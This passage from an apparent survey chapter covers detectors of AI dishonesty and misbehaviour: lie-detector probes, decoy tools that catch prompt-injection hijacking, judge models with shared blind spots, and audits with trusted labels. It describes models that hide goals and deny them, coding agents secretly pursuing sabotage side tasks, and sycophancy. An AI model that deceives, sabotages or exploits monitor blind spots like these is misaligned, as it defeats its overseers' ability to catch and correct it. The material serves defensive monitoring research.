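A detector can also fail when every training label is correct. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Each detector was a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's middle-layer activations at the last word of the answer.

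Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the detectors on DolusChat, where an assistant has sensitive facts in its instructions and either tells the user the truth or deceives them. Some detectors were trained on other DolusChat examples, some on 1,000 MASK examples of models under pressure to deceive, and some on the 612 simple statements of fact in TrueFalseFacts. At every threshold in the table, the detector catches 90% of the lies. The false-alarm rates are from their tests, and the last column applies those rates to the running example.

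| Model | Training data | Honest answers flagged | Precision at 1% dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 75% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 20% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 32% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 1% to 2% |

A reviewer using the transferred Qwen detector would find lies hardly more often than by reading conversations at random. Methods for correcting noisy labels can't help here, because the labels were not noisy. The kind of lie changed between the datasets, and so did other features such as topic, length and style.

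In practice the problem could be worse. The researchers set the thresholds using labeled answers from DolusChat itself. A developer with no labels from the new setting wouldn't know which threshold catches 90% of lies there.

A detector's performance also depends on the source of its training answers. A detector trained on prewritten text, mostly from other companies' models, performed badly on the monitored model's own text. When set to a high detection rate, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely fixed this for the 70-billion-parameter version. One advantage of users' flags is that they apply to the deployed system's own answers.

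### Decoy tools

Some proxies work better because researchers set up the situation so that the agent's actions indicate the label. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) detects when agents follow malicious instructions hidden in the emails or documents they read. It adds three fake tools to an agent's tool list, with names so plainly malicious that no legitimate task would need them. An agent that calls one has almost certainly been hijacked. The full system, which also checks for planted passwords and unapproved values such as unknown account numbers, raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.79%.

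Rassul and Rashid then used the decoy calls as training labels. Their classifier uses patterns in an agent's behavior, such as how many tools it called and whether it gathered data before changing anything. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on held-out runs and 0.990 on runs by models not in its training data.

These scores apply only to hijackings in which the agent called a decoy tool. In 512 attack runs per model, GPT-5-mini called decoy tools 59 times, GPT-4o-mini 15 times, DeepSeek-V3 8 times and Llama 3.3 never. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 were the unseen models, so the transfer result is probably based on few positive cases. Most of the attacks failed, but an attack can succeed without a decoy call, so a missing call doesn't prove that the agent behaved well.

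Decoy calls are therefore like user flags without the false alarms. They fit the standard setup for learning from positive and unlabeled data much better than flags do, but the hijackings that trigger a decoy may still differ from those that don't. They also don't measure lying, since an agent can deceive its user without calling any tool.

### Falsehoods that the transcript exposes

*Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), labels contextual falsehoods, which are statements that contradict something established earlier in the same transcript. This avoids having to judge intent. If a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant tells the user it passed, the transcript alone is enough to label the statement. The resulting dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources.

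Most of them are existing conversations with a question added at the end. For example, after the assistant has answered truthfully or deceptively, the user asks, "Did you answer accurately?"

| Earlier answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Honest | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Falsehood | Honest |

A detector has to relate the final word to the earlier answer, because neither alone determines the label. The researchers also balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. They limited each source to 8,000 transcripts so that no single kind of lie would dominate.

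An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but this estimate comes from comparing them with the verdicts of an AI judge, Claude Fable 5. Other AI judges had already filtered the data, so the estimate would not include any mistake that all the judges make.

Detectors trained on FIBS transferred to a quite different task, spotting the steps in which a coding agent worked on a hidden side task. They reached an AUC of 98.7% on one benchmark and 98.0% on another, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was larger at a strict threshold of 1% false alarms, where the best detector for one large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a Kimi K3 monitor. However, the researchers chose that threshold using the test data, and the agents were told to pursue the side tasks.

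The detectors also worked on some lies that no reader could recognize from the text. Eight test models had hidden goals and denied them. Another model could truthfully make the same denial, so only the activations could distinguish the lie from the truth. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not have believed it had the goal. A much simpler signal, the model's own tendency to admit or deny having lied, did about as well on average.

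This transfer is far better than the earlier lie detectors achieved, though the tests differ and the later study also used larger models and more flexible detectors. The amount of training data seems to be part of the reason, since performance on one of the sabotage benchmarks kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, drawn evenly from all 28 sources.

The target is still narrower than dishonesty because it excludes statements that are true but misleading. Most of the transcripts are also artificial, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

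### Contrast labels for sycophancy

Sycophancy often leaves no contradiction in the text. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, label it by comparing a model's answers with and without pressure:

1. Ask 30 times whether something, such as cleaning up after pets, is good or bad.
2. Keep the topic only if at least 80% of the answers agree.
3. Start a new conversation in which the user states the opposite preference but gives no argument, and ask again 30 times.
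4. Label each answer that follows the user's preference sycophantic, and each one that keeps the original view non-sycophantic.

With 600 everyday topics and 17 models, this produced 290,460 labeled answers. Between 5% and 56% of a model's answers were reversals.

The comparison removes much of the difference between topics and between models, but some errors remain. If a model calls a habit good in 95% of its neutral answers, about 5% of its later answers would count as reversals even if it ignored the user. That equals the total reversal rate of the least sycophantic model. The size of this problem depends on how far above 80% the agreement among neutral answers was. Some reversals may also be reasonable. Reversals were most common on topics such as education and relationships, where a person's preference can be relevant to whether a choice is good for them.

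Detecting these reversals from the answer alone was difficult. The best detector had an average AUC of 70.1%, and two language models acting as judges without training averaged 59.0% and 53.6%. Detectors trained and tested on the same model family averaged 66.7%, compared with 59.5% when tested on other families. Training on several families at once worked much better. Training on nine open models gave an AUC of 79.5% on GPT models.

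The scores are low partly because an answer doesn't show what the model would have said without the user's opinion. Two models could write the same paragraph against early retirement, one regardless of the user's opinion and the other only because the user holds that view. The researchers also told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed obvious clues that real conversations may contain. A developer could instead detect the behavior by repeating the question without the user's opinion and comparing the answers. This takes more computing but needs no trained classifier.

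### What separates good proxies from bad ones

The quality of a proxy depends on more than how many of its labels are wrong. The transferred lie detectors failed despite having correct labels, and a user flag can contain useful information even if it is usually wrong.

It matters more whether the training data include cases in which the likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. Latent Guard's basic training set has no harmful requests that the model answered and no harmless ones that it refused. In FIBS, "Yes" is sometimes true and sometimes false, so a detector can't succeed by learning the word. A developer can count such cases before training, and if there are none, more data of the same kind won't help.

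Adding harmless examples to the training data can also move the errors to other kinds of requests. Mishra and colleagues trained detectors on harmless requests that sound alarming, and the detectors became much better at not flagging such requests. But at a threshold chosen on alarming requests, a simple detector flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models themselves refused 4%. The training data needs examples of each kind of harmless case the detector will be used on.

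The detector's input must also include the information that determined the label. A transcript containing a contextual falsehood includes the fact that contradicts it, but if the detector is given only the final answer, it can't tell whether there was a reversal.

Finally, a detector's high score against the proxy's own labels is weak evidence that it detects dishonesty or harm. Testing on another dataset revealed the lie detectors' false alarms, and testing on sabotage gave better evidence for FIBS than more held-out transcripts would have.

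### Model judges as labelers

A judge model is the most flexible proxy because it can apply a written definition to almost any conversation. *AutoMonitor-Bench*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues (January 2026), tests 22 such judges on 1,505 pairs of responses, where only one response in each pair contains misbehavior. The share of misbehavior the judges missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Judges that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the two rates had a correlation of −0.54), so miss rates differ partly because some judges flag responses more readily than others.

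Errors also depended on the type of misbehavior. Judges often missed sycophancy and bias but rarely raised false alarms about them. For safety violations, asking judges to quote evidence reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. A developer who used one judge to label everything would therefore get a detector that is too lenient on sycophancy and possibly too strict on safety.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve a small judge by training it on 153,581 examples of safety violations and sycophancy. None of the examples showed specification gaming, where a system satisfies a task's wording or checks but not its purpose.

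| | Insecure code: misses | Insecure code: false alarms | Gaming in code: misses | Gaming in code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| After training | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% |

After training on insecure code, the judge became almost perfect at classifying it. On gaming, it missed more cases than before but raised far fewer false alarms, so its balanced error fell slightly, from 42% to 38.5%. Training made the judge less likely to flag unfamiliar misbehavior but not much better at recognizing it.

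### When judges make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy for one judge's errors is to ask several. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c),

where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 2.6.

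When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Some of the unanimous errors may be defensible readings, since people also disagreed about many of the sentences.

Better judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did not make the errors more independent.

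Suppose two judges like these label the 100,000 conversations in the running example, and each is wrong on 8% of both honest and dishonest ones. The chance that both are wrong about a conversation is 0.08² + c × 0.08 × 0.92. If a developer labels a conversation dishonest only when both judges flag it, the results are:

| | Lies labeled | Honest conversations labeled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
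| One judge alone | 920 | 7,920 | 10% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 846 | 634 | 57% |
| Two judges, correlation of 0.56 | 888 | 4,714 | 16% |

Mistakes that judges share act as systematic error because they recur on the same kinds of case. If similar training has led all the judges to rate fluent answers with detailed citations as honest, they will repeatedly mislabel convincing lies. These errors don't average out as scattered ones would, so the detector learns them. A label model that estimates reliability from agreement makes this worse, because it counts the judges' shared errors as evidence that they are reliable.

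The cause of the correlation isn't clear. In the main panel of ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from five open models, judges from the same model family shared more errors than others on one dataset but not on another. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three leading judges from different companies.

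Smarter ways of combining the judges' votes don't help much either. Kohli found that the Dawid-Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the main test, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer on those pairs.

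## What a small set of trusted labels adds

When all the users or judges make the same mistake, only a label from outside the group can reveal it. Experts are too slow to label everything, but a few hundred expert reviews can measure what the user and judge labels miss and help train the detector.

### A good score against the wrong labels

In the example with systematic errors, which has four kinds of conversation, a detector could learn what people complain about and raise an alarm on every obvious lie and every unwelcome refusal. The developer could then test it on flags and compare it with a perfect detector of lies.

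| | Learned complaints | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Flagged conversations caught | 89% | 29% |
| Alarms that users had flagged | 19% | 20% |
| Lies caught | 20% | 100% |
| Alarms that are lies | 6% | 100% |

The developer sees only the first three rows. The detector that learned to predict complaints catches three times as many flagged conversations with about the same apparent precision, so the developer will choose it even though it misses all 800 convincing lies.

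*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) cites an argument by Dorner and Hardt that, for comparing two yes-or-no classifiers, many noisy labels are better than fewer cleaned ones. This advice is sensible when errors are random, because the better classifier still tends to score higher. Errors in user flags are not random, so more flags would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) argues that most research on noisy labels tries to make training more robust and neglects whether the reported test results can be trusted.

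The same problem arises when developers choose training settings. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained language models on labels from simple rules and used a separate validation set to choose the settings. When the validation labels came from the same rules, the chosen models barely improved on the rules and did no better than models with random settings. With clean validation labels, every method beat the rules.

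### Auditing the conversations nobody flagged

Reviewing the 695 flagged conversations confirms 200 lies, which gives the precision of the flags. The review provides no information about the 800 lies that nobody flagged, and its result would be the same if there were 80 or 8,000 of them.

To estimate how many lies users didn't flag, the developer has to review unflagged conversations. In a random 1,000 of the 99,305, which take 233 hours to review, the developer finds about eight lies. That scales to 8/1,000 × 99,305, or about 794 missed lies. Because this estimate is based on only eight lies, its exact 95% interval is wide, from about 340 to 1,560. Together with the 200 confirmed lies, that interval implies a reporting rate between 11% and 37%. Unlike the estimates from extreme scores, this one doesn't depend on any assumption about why users flag.

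Rarer lies are harder to count this way. If only 100 unflagged conversations contain a certain kind of lie, the sample will contain one on average. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) calculates that there is then a 37% chance of finding none and estimating zero, and a 26% chance of finding at least two and overestimating by a factor of two or more.

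A detector can direct the reviewers to conversations that are more likely to contain lies. Suppose it catches 80% of lies and raises false alarms on 5% of honest conversations, like the yes-or-no detector described earlier. Among the unflagged conversations, it raises 5,565 alarms, 640 of them on lies. The other 93,740 conversations contain the remaining 160 lies. The developer reviews a random 300 of the alarms and a random 700 of the other conversations.

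Each reviewed conversation is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, because alarms were sampled at a higher rate and a raw count would exaggerate how common lies are. An alarm had a 300/5,565 chance of selection and counts as 18.6 conversations. A conversation without an alarm had a 700/93,740 chance and counts as 134. On average, reviewers find 34.5 lies among the sampled alarms and 1.2 among the other sampled conversations, so the weighted total is 640 + 160 = 800 lies.

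The next table compares three ways to choose 1,000 conversations. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and they are rough because reviewers find so few lies.

| Conversations reviewed | Lies found, on average | Standard error | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 8 | 279 | 250 to 1,350 |
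| 300 alarms from the good detector, 700 others | 36 | 177 | 450 to 1,150 |
| 300 alarms from the detector that learned complaints, 700 others | 9 | 324 | 170 to 1,430 |

With the good detector, the audit is as precise as about 2,500 random reviews. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lies the detector misses, because each one found in review adds 134 to the estimate. The same reviews also measure the detector, which catches an estimated 640 of the 800 unflagged lies.

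The third row is worse than random sampling because the detector learned to predict complaints, so more of the reviews go to refusals and fewer go to the conversations that contain the convincing lies. The weights keep the estimate right on average, but it varies more. In this example, lowering the alarm threshold to 0.02 would solve the problem, though the developer can't know that before the audit. At that threshold, a detector that predicted flags perfectly would also raise alarms on convincing lies, and the same split of reviews would give a standard error of about 80.

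Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, protect against bad scores by mixing score-based sampling with uniform sampling. They estimate where the model makes large errors and choose the mixture with the lowest expected variance. In a test on an election survey, sampling based on a model trained on little data did worse than sampling people uniformly, and the mixture did better than either.

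Pinterest uses this kind of audit every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The chance of selecting a post depends on its views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, so even a post with a very low score can be selected. Pinterest never uses the score as a label. Across policies, the estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is evidence that counting reports is a poor way to measure how common a problem is.

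### Correcting cheap labels with trusted ones

The audit so far uses cheap labels only to decide what to review. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, also includes them in the estimate:

share of lies = average cheap label over all conversations − average of (cheap label − trusted label) over the reviewed sample.

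The trusted labels are 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest conversation. In the running example, 0.695% of conversations are flagged. A random sample of 1,000 from all the conversations contains about five false flags and eight missed lies, so the average of flag minus label is (5 − 8)/1,000, or −0.3%. Subtracting this from 0.695% gives an estimated lie rate of 0.995%, close to the true 1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction the rectifier. It works for biased labels because their average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

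E[cheap] − (E[cheap] − E[true]) = E[true].

If a forum falsely flags 5,000 honest answers, the average flag rises by five percentage points, but so does the average difference in the reviewed sample. The reviewed conversations must come from the same population, so an audit from January can't correct for a flagging campaign in February. The proxy labels must also come from a model that didn't train on the reviewed cases. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a variant for developers who need the same trusted labels to train the model and to correct its labels.

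How much the method helps depends on how well the cheap labels track the truth. The 95% interval is approximately the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (cheap − true)/n + variance of cheap/N),

where n is the number of reviewed cases and N is the number with only cheap labels. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 trusted labels with the method and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, the saving was smaller, 764 labels instead of 900.

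When lies are rare, the basic formula makes the estimate less precise. Reviewing 1,000 random conversations without using the flags gives an interval of ±0.62 percentage points. Adding the flags widens it to ±0.71, because they mislabel 1,295 of the 100,000 conversations, while labeling every conversation honest would mislabel only 1,000. Using the 80%-recall detector instead of the flags widens it to ±1.38, because the detector raises so many false alarms.

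The solution is to multiply the untrusted labels by a weight in both parts of the formula. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a way to choose this weight automatically. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from trusted labels alone. For the flags, the best weight is about 0.28, which gives ±0.60, a gain equivalent to roughly 60 extra reviews. For the detector, it is about 0.14, which gives ±0.58, a gain equivalent to roughly 115 extra reviews.

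For rare misbehavior, a detector is much more useful for choosing what to review than for filling in the missing labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model for both. Their method selects more of the cases where the model is uncertain for review, relies on its predictions where it is confident, and weights each correction by the inverse of the case's probability of being reviewed.

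### Are weak labels worth training on?

Trusted labels can also train the detector, which may make accusations and proxy signals unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues tested this for rule-generated labels on eight text datasets. Methods for learning from those labels relied on clean validation data to choose their settings, and training directly on the clean data worked better in almost all cases.

For most classification tasks, ten clean examples per class were enough to match or beat COSINE, one of the best methods for weak labels. Zhu and colleagues also trained models on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences for tasks that label names in text), the weak labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Plain training on the weak labels, followed by training on the clean ones, did about as well as more complicated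 methods.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that those datasets were too easy. They chose tasks with more classes, rarer classes or specialized content, and wrote better labeling rules. They measured how many clean labels a model needed before the weak ones stopped helping. On bank customers' questions, with 77 classes, the model needed more than 1,000. On a task about chemicals and proteins, better rules raised the number from about 800 to 1,600.

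The results conflict less than the titles suggest. With 77 classes, 1,000 labels is only 13 per class, close to the ten in the earlier paper. The stronger evidence for weak labels comes from a search for unfair clauses in terms of service, where over 90% of sentences belong to one class. A model trained first on weak labels and then on 200 clean labels reached an F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.35 for a model trained on the clean labels alone. Of these tasks, this one is the most similar to detecting rare lies. But a law student wrote the labeling rules specifically to find those clauses, and user flags are much less targeted.

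Collecting ten examples per class also takes more expert time when one class is rare. Reviewing 35 conversations that users flagged would yield about ten lies in eight hours, but eight or nine of them would be obvious. The labels would be correct, but the sample would still reflect the users' bias because users chose which cases the experts saw. Finding ten lies by reviewing unflagged conversations at random takes about 290 hours. Reviewing only the unflagged conversations that the good detector picks out takes about 20 hours, but the sample will lack the lies that this detector misses.

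Zhu and colleagues varied how often the clean labels agreed with the weak ones, and performance dropped substantially when they agreed in more than 70% of cases. Clean labels that confirm the weak ones can reinforce their bias. For a detector trained on flags, the most useful clean labels are therefore those for convincing lies that nobody flagged and refusals that users wrongly flagged.

### Dividing a budget

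*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studies how to divide a fixed budget between many weak labels and a few correct ones. A small language model produced the weak labels at an assumed price of $0.10 each, and correct labels cost $1 each. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained on the weak labels first, then the correct ones. The table shows the best result on three balanced yes-or-no tasks.

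| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, the model learns more from many weak labels than from a handful of correct ones. With $257, nine in ten labels should be weak, which splits the money about evenly between weak and correct labels at these prices. At that budget, using the correct labels on the cases where the model was most uncertain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Once the developer can afford enough correct labels, the weak ones no longer help.

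Stronger pretrained models need fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy on a general knowledge test with only ten examples. A current model might learn to detect lies from a few trusted examples if it already represents the difference between lies and honest answers.

User flags cost almost nothing, so the developer will collect them however the budget is spent. The budget then mostly determines which conversations the experts review. Experts' labels can also help decide how much weight to give each source of cheap labels. Li and Cai show that the number of clean labels this takes depends on what the unlabeled data leave unresolved, not on how many features the detector has.

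### Learning which weak labels to believe

Trusted labels can also teach a program to recognize when an untrusted label is reliable. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from a weak model's activations whether that model's answer is correct. The network learns from a dataset with known answers, then scores the weak model's answers on a new dataset whose correct answers are unknown. They then train a stronger model on only the highest-scoring answers.

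For general knowledge, the researchers trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions and tested the method on five others. The table shows the accuracy of two of the student models.

| Training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels chosen by trust score | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

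In five of the eight teacher-student pairings, the difference between using trusted weak labels and correct ones was not statistically significant. Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. The trusted weak labels worked better than correct ones for several Qwen students, but OLMo2-13B reached only 41.5% with them, compared with 54.5% with correct labels.

Developers could use this method with AI judges, whose activations they can read, but not with users. The method also became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A network trained to recognize a judge's mistakes about quotations may therefore be poor at recognizing the judge's mistakes about an agent's actions. The network also tended to select easier chess puzzles. If it did the same with conversations, it would keep obvious lies and discard many convincing ones.

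A developer still has to decide how high a trust score must be. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small trusted set from the new task. For the labels above a given threshold, they add a safety margin to the observed error rate:

upper limit = observed error rate + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where n is the number of trusted cases above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. They then keep as many labels as possible while holding this limit below a target. With a target of 10%, they kept 16.1% of the labels. Even if every checked label is correct, a 10% limit with δ = 5% takes 150 trusted cases above the threshold.

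### Finding wrong labels without discarding the rare class

As shown earlier, a search for mislabeled cases can discard every correct flag, because a model trained on flags gives a low score even to statements that are certainly lies. In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) use a separate set of labeled cases to correct the model's probabilities before the search. One of their methods, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the share of positive cases among cases with similar scores, and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score.

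Researchers tested four search methods on 19 datasets labeled by rules. They removed the suspect examples each method found and trained a classifier on the rest. Calibration lowered the classifier's test loss on 12 to 16 of the datasets, depending on the method. Without calibration, the search removed too many examples from the rare classes. In a collection of text messages, the five most suspicious labels were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, the top five included two spam messages that the rules had missed.

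A few dozen calibration cases helped, and the benefit leveled off in the hundreds. When the calibration labels had the same errors as the training labels, the search did about as well as with no calibration. However, the researchers also used a clean validation set to choose among 1,440 combinations of settings, so the full procedure needs more trusted labels than calibration alone. In the running example, a random set of 100 conversations contains only one lie on average.

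With random flags, calibration would fix the earlier problem completely. The ideal detector gives lies 0.2 and honest conversations 0.005, and calibrating on enough trusted labels would turn these scores into 1 and 0. All 1,295 wrong labels would then disagree with the calibrated scores.

With systematic flags, the detector scores refusals 0.15 and convincing lies 0.0375, and isotonic regression can't reverse that order. At best, it gives both groups the same probability of being lies, 800/3,800 or 21%. The label "honest" on an unflagged convincing lie therefore still gets a 79% probability of being correct. To separate the groups, the detector has to train on trusted examples of both.

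### When experts are wrong

All these methods treat the expert's label as the truth. Even rare expert mistakes can distort an audit of rare misbehavior. Suppose experts catch 90% of lies and wrongly label 0.5% of honest conversations as lies. In 1,000 random unflagged conversations, they will label about 12 as lies, but five of those will be honest. The audit then estimates about 1,210 missed lies, when there are 800.

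Dobi and colleagues face this problem with the language model that labels Pinterest's samples. They estimate the model's recall r and false-positive rate f by comparing it with human experts. They can then correct the measured share, like the share of flags earlier, by subtracting f and dividing by r − f. Human reviewers' false positives are also fairly easy to reduce, because a second team can recheck the 12 apparent lies in under three hours.

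Missed lies are harder to correct, because rechecking the other 988 conversations would nearly double the cost of the audit. A lie that fooled the user may also fool the expert. Suppose experts recognize every obvious lie but only half of the convincing ones. If they reviewed every conversation, they would find 415 of the 800 unflagged lies. A larger random sample would narrow the interval around 415 rather than the true count of 800. A detector that flagged the other 385 would appear to raise false alarms, and further training on expert labels would teach it to ignore them.

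Sometimes a stronger source can check the reference labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a chess engine to examine moves that their trust network accepted but the dataset marked wrong. The engine often rated those moves higher than the dataset's answers. Replacing the selected labels with the dataset's answers changed fewer than 5% of them and slightly lowered the accuracy of all four student models tested.

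No such engine exists for honesty in general, but experts can often use evidence that the user didn't have, such as the agent's activity log or the document it claimed to quote. A developer can also mix in conversations with planted lies to measure what fraction the experts catch. If they catch 52% of the planted lies, dividing 415 by 0.52 brings the estimate back to about 800. This correction assumes that the planted lies are as hard to recognize as the real ones, which the developer can't verify using only the lies that the experts found.
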